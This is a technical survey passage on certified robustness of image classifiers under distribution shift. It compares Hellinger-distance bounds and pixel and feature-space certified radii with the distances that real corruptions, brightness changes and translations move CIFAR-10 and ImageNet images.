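*Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also combines random changes with large margins, but it certifies each input's prediction separately. Finding the accuracy over a whole distribution would still require estimating how many inputs have a certificate and how many certified predictions are correct.

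### Measuring overlap instead of distance

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the *Hellinger distance*, which depends on how much two distributions overlap, not on how far apart their points are. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The method requires only a loss with a known maximum, so the classifier can be any program that produces predictions.

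For classification error, the bound has a simple geometric form. Let e be the source error and ρ the Hellinger distance. Choose angles a and b such that sin²a = e and cos b = 1 − ρ². Then

target error ≤ sin²(a + b)

as long as a + b is at most 90 degrees. With a source error of 10%, the target error is at most 20% for ρ = 0.1, 32% for ρ = 0.2 and 46% for ρ = 0.3. A distribution that only makes the misclassified inputs more common reaches the limit exactly, so no better bound is possible from these two numbers.

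The distance compares joint distributions of inputs and labels, so the bound still holds when labels change. In the earlier example with two separate regions, the Hellinger distance is 1, so the method correctly gives no guarantee.

Weber and colleagues tested this on ColoredMNIST, where digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red in the training data, and the colours are swapped in the test data. They mixed the two sets in different proportions. If a tenth of the target images have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance is about 0.23. A classifier that relies entirely on colour makes no errors on the source and gets every swapped image wrong, so its target error is 10%, which matches the formula. In their plots, the certificates were close to the measured error.

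They also computed 99%-confidence certificates for an ImageNet classifier and for language models. On CIFAR-10 and on a set of restaurant and business reviews, they drew 100,000 random changes to the class proportions. The measured errors always stayed within the certified limits, often well inside them.

In a comparison with the bounds of Sinha et al. and Cranko et al., the Hellinger bound was much tighter, and it stayed the same as the network grew while the other two loosened. The test used points in a plane, drawn from two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and shifted them all by the same amount. A shift of 1 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.34 because the shifted cloud still overlaps most of the original. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift would give a distance of almost exactly 1 and no guarantee. Shifted photographs may be more like the second case, since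 a small change in brightness can leave the two distributions with no images in common. A Wasserstein bound would still apply to such a change.

Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from samples is also largely unsolved. They could calculate it in their experiments because they constructed the shifts themselves.

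## Comparing guaranteed distances with the shifts that occur

Researchers usually certify images with pixel values from 0 to 1 at Euclidean distances between 0.14 (36/255) and 1. Whether these guarantees help under distribution shift depends on how far real changes move an image.

### Everyday changes in pixel distance

Raising each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by c moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 55c. One step on the 256-level brightness scale is 0.0039, so brightening the whole image by one step moves it 0.22, which is more than the smallest usual radius. Raising every value by a tenth of the full scale moves the image about 5.5, provided no value is clipped at the maximum.

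Random noise with a standard deviation of one step also moves the image by about 0.22. Rounding exact pixel values to 256 levels moves it by about 0.06.

Small translations can be very large in this distance. Suppose the left half of an image is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white, which changes 96 numbers by 1 and moves the image a distance of √96 ≈ 9.8. If the two halves are greys that differ by 0.1, the distance is 0.98.

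CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that the frost corruption moves an image by an average of 6.9 at the mildest level and between 10.1 and 11.4 at the other four.

The Euclidean distance between classes is harder to state, because *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* used the maximum norm. It found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in that norm, so their Euclidean distance is at least 0.212 and could be as large as 11.7. Both images can have a radius of 0.14 only if their Euclidean distance is at least 0.28, which the lower limit does not ensure. The actual distance is probably much larger than 0.212, because at 0.212 the images would differ in only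 one of their 3,072 values. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest maximum-norm distance was zero because one image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. After Yang and colleagues removed three examples, the smallest distance was 0.094.

In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) set the size of test noise to half the smallest distance between images of different classes. For CIFAR-10, they change each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.106, or 27 brightness steps. Noise this small can't make two images from different classes identical, so a good enough classifier could avoid any loss of accuracy. The noise still moves an image by about 3.4 in Euclidean distance, 24 times the smallest radius commonly used for guarantees. Training with a little noise also slightly improved accuracy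 on clean images.

The last comparison is with the distance to the nearest training image. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* measures how this distance shrinks as the CIFAR-10 training set grows, and finds that the images behave as if they had about 28 dimensions. By that estimate, it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring the typical nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1. The same estimate implies a typical distance of about 9 for the actual 50,000 images.

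| Change to a CIFAR-10 image, or certified radius | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 256 brightness levels | 0.06 |
| **Smallest usual radius** | **0.14** |
| One step brighter everywhere, or random noise of one step | 0.22 |
| **Largest usual radius for CIFAR-10** | **0.42** |
| **Largest usual radius for ImageNet** | **1** |
| Random noise of up to 27 steps | 3.4 |
| A tenth of the scale brighter everywhere | 5.5 |
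| Mildest frost | 6.9 |
| Replacing a test image with its nearest training image | about 9 |
| Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel | 9.8 |
| Frost at the third level | 11.4 |

The radius of 1 in this table is smaller than it looks. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changing every number by one brightness step (1/255) moves the photograph a Euclidean distance of about 1.5.

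### Why balls around training images leave most images uncovered

Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 until its certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images was almost perfect at a distance of 1. Nearly every training image was then an anchor with a radius of at least 1, but a typical test image is about 9 from the nearest anchor. The network was much less accurate on test images, and the guarantees around the anchors were almost irrelevant to which of them it classified correctly.

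A test image can still have its own certified radius. For the nearest-neighbour rule in pixel space, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) defines the margin as the distance to the nearest example of the wrong class minus the distance to the nearest example of the right class. As with prototypes, half of this margin is a certified radius. If the nearest cat is 8.7 away and the nearest dog is 9.5 away, the prediction stays "cat" for any change to the image smaller than 0.4.

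Collecting more images hardly helps, because with 28 effective dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as many images. By the same rule, reaching a distance of 0.14 would take about 10⁵⁵ images, though this is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates so far.

Prach and Lampert also prove how many examples are always enough. Suppose that some classifier is correct on all the data and stays correct under any change of up to δ in the maximum norm. The nearest-neighbour rule then reaches an average accuracy of at least 99%, even under changes of up to δ/2, if the number of training examples is at least

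37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

where d is the number of dimensions and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof divides the input space into boxes with sides of length δ. With 37 times as many examples as boxes, the chance that a test point falls into a box without a training example is at most 1%. Otherwise, some training example lies within δ of the test point. It has the right label, because the classes must be at least 2δ apart. Changing the test point by δ/2 leaves that example at most 1.5δ away, while every example of another class is at least 1.5δ away.

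For CIFAR-10 and a δ of 8/255, the bound is 37 × 32³⁰⁷², or about 10⁴⁶²⁵ examples. That many would be enough, but fewer might be too. The bound has to hold even for data spread evenly over every box, while the proof only needs to count boxes that contain data. If all photographs fell into a million boxes, 37 million examples would be enough. The bound also doesn't limit other learning methods, which may extend what they learn to boxes without examples.

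Prach and Lampert show that some problems need enormous amounts of data by constructing one. In the version for 50,000 training examples, each input has 22 features that are randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations. A 23rd feature is tiny, and its sign gives the label. A classifier that reads this feature is always right, but a tiny change to the input can erase the feature. A robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination separately, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all such rules, the classifier's robust accuracy is below 51%, where guessing would get 50%.

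CIFAR-10 seems to share some of this difficulty. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 of the 3,072 components, only 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. When they added the first 16 components back, the ordinary network reached 86%, but a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached only 35% certified robust accuracy, compared with 62% on complete images. Ordinary networks can therefore use faint patterns that a certified network has to ignore.

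### Certified models on corrupted images

One can also compute a new certificate at each shifted image. This certificate is still valid, but its radius may be smaller and the prediction may be wrong. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) did this for classifiers that use randomized smoothing. The next table shows the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The baseline models were trained on images with Gaussian noise. FourierMix, the paper's own method, also randomly alters the frequency components of the training images and penalises the model when its predictions for different versions of an image disagree.

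| Test images | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, FourierMix | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |

The baseline's average radius fell most under changes that affect large areas of the image, by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. Other CIFAR-10 models without certificates stayed accurate on these corruptions, so difficulty alone does not explain the drop there. Sun, Mehra and colleagues explain that natural images vary mostly over large areas, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale. Training with such noise therefore mainly prepares a model for fine-grained changes.

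The direction of a change may also matter. A random change of length 10 is spread over all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so it moves the image only about 0.18 in any given direction and probably won't cross a flat decision boundary that is 1 away. Frost brightens many neighbouring pixels together, so more of the change may be in a direction that affects the classifier's output.

Most of the improvement came from the penalty on disagreement. With Gaussian noise and a simpler form of this penalty, the average radius over all corruptions rose from 0.363 to 0.439 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.256 to 0.395 on ImageNet. FourierMix reached 0.460 on CIFAR-10 and 0.397 on ImageNet.

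An improvement on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. Training with AutoAugment, a standard collection of image alterations, raised the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of ten corruptions. Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute this partly to the overlap between AutoAugment's alterations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They tested smoothed models, and networks built from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may respond differently.

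*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that training against worst-case changes of only 0.1 also made models more robust to much larger corruptions. No proof guarantees this benefit, so one has to test for it on each kind of shift.

### Do distances between features work better?

Distances based on a network's internal features can reflect the severity of a change better than pixel distances. For the frost corruption in CIFAR-10-C, the Euclidean pixel distance peaks at 11.4 at the third severity level, then falls to 10.3. LPIPS, a feature-based distance, rises at every level, from 0.077 to 0.266.

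These numbers can't be compared directly with a certified radius, because every encoder has its own scale. The distance a shift moves the features should instead be compared with the distance the head guarantees on the same features. In the running example, the anchor's radius is 1.57. If the features of a clean test photograph are 0.9 from the anchor, then by the triangle inequality the anchor still covers the photograph after any shift that moves its features by less than 0.67.

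Corruption benchmarks contain clean and corrupted versions of the same image, so one can run both through the encoder and count how many images stay within their spare distance. Photographs from a new camera have no clean versions, but one can run the coverage test on them directly.

An ordinary encoder has no useful limit on how far a small pixel change can move its features. DreamSim, a measure of image similarity, combines features from three vision transformers into a distance between 0 and 2. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo et al., 2023) attacked 500 ImageNet images with pixel changes of at most 1. The altered images looked the same as the originals, but their average DreamSim distance from them was about 0.6. DreamSim can give a similar distance to two images with clearly different content.

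LipSim replaces the encoder with a network that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and produces feature vectors of length 1. The distance between two images is 1 minus the dot product of their feature vectors. If one image changes by ε, its feature vector changes by at most ε. The other image's feature vector has length 1, so the distance also changes by at most ε.

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained this network to imitate DreamSim's features on ImageNet. They then tested both on the NIGHT dataset, where the task is to choose which of two variations of an image people found more similar to the original. The table gives the share of choices that matched people's judgements when an attack could change the original image.

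| Measure | No attack | Attack of size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% |

LipSim's proofs cover fewer cases than its results under attack suggest. For the same network, the certified share falls from 62.9% at a distance of 0.14 to 11.2% at 0.42. Training with a larger margin raised the share at 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered the score without an attack to 82.9%.

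LipSim's guarantee is too weak to be useful for the larger shifts in the first table. Making a CIFAR-10 image brighter by a tenth of the scale moves it by 5.5, so its LipSim distance to any other image is guaranteed to change by at most 5.5. That distance is never more than 2, so it could take any possible value without breaking the guarantee. The training also included copies of images with altered brightness, contrast and colour, which may teach the network to ignore such changes but doesn't guarantee that it will.

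### What a small or large constant costs

To keep a guarantee in pixel space and tolerate large shifts, a feature map would have to move shifted images back towards their originals without stretching other distances much. This is easy for some shifts. For example, subtracting an image's average brightness from every pixel has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and exactly cancels a uniform change in brightness, as long as no pixel value is clipped. It also makes an all-black image identical to an all-white one, which would be a problem if brightness mattered to the label.

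Translation can be treated similarly. LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, uses L2 pooling, which summarises a grid of values by its Euclidean length. This pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and shifting the grid with wrap-around edges doesn't change its output. But LipNeXt also uses information about each position, so its features can still depend on where the animal is.

Darkness is harder to handle. Suppose daylight photographs of a cat and a dog are 8 apart in pixel space. A classifier could then certify a radius of up to 4 around each. At a tenth of the brightness, the same two pictures are 0.8 apart. Suppose a feature map with Lipschitz constant K gives each dark picture the same features as its daylight original. The features of the two dark pictures can be at most 0.8K apart, so the features of the daylight pictures are also at most 0.8K apart.

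If K is 1, the two classes are at most 0.8 apart in feature space, and no head can certify more than 0.4 around both. If K is 10, the classes can stay 8 apart and the head can certify 4, but dividing by K to return to pixel space gives 0.4 again. Undoing the darkness therefore reduces the guaranteed distance in daylight by nine-tenths. A feature map that doesn't undo it can keep the radius of 4, but if a typical pixel value is 0.5, a dark picture is about 25 from its daylight original, so the anchor's radius doesn't cover it.

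Local constants partly solve this problem. The feature map only needs to be steep near dark pictures, so a bound that applies only near the daylight picture could certify a radius of up to 4 there. The dark pictures would still have a radius of at most 0.4, because the other class is 0.8 away. The local bound would also have to stay tight over a ball of radius 4, which is difficult for deep networks.

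### Which shifts these guarantees suit

A guarantee in pixel space works well against sensor noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise. Noise of one brightness step moves a 224 by 224 photograph a distance of about 1.5. Reducing the photograph to 32 by 32 pixels by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 cuts the noise in each pixel to a seventh of a step, so the smaller image moves only 0.03, well within a radius of 0.14. Brightening the whole photograph by one step still moves the smaller image 0.22. Averaging also removes fine detail from the classifier's input.

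A guarantee in feature space may suit gradual drift, such as dust collecting on a lens, if the encoder already largely ignores the change. Because small movements add up, each distance measurement should start from the original anchors. Weekly movements of 0.1 in the same direction would use up the spare 0.67 in the earlier example by the seventh week.

For text, Brau and colleagues describe a certificate by Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance as the number of edits needed to turn one text into another. This measure suits a few typing errors, but a change of topic or writing style usually alters most of the text.

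A new setting, such as night driving or another hospital, or a new style, such as sketches in place of photographs, often changes images by far more than any usual pixel radius. An encoder may still put such images near the right anchors, but confirming this requires labelled examples from the new data. For new classes, a larger radius can make the classifier worse, since a larger ball around a cat anchor may include more images of foxes.
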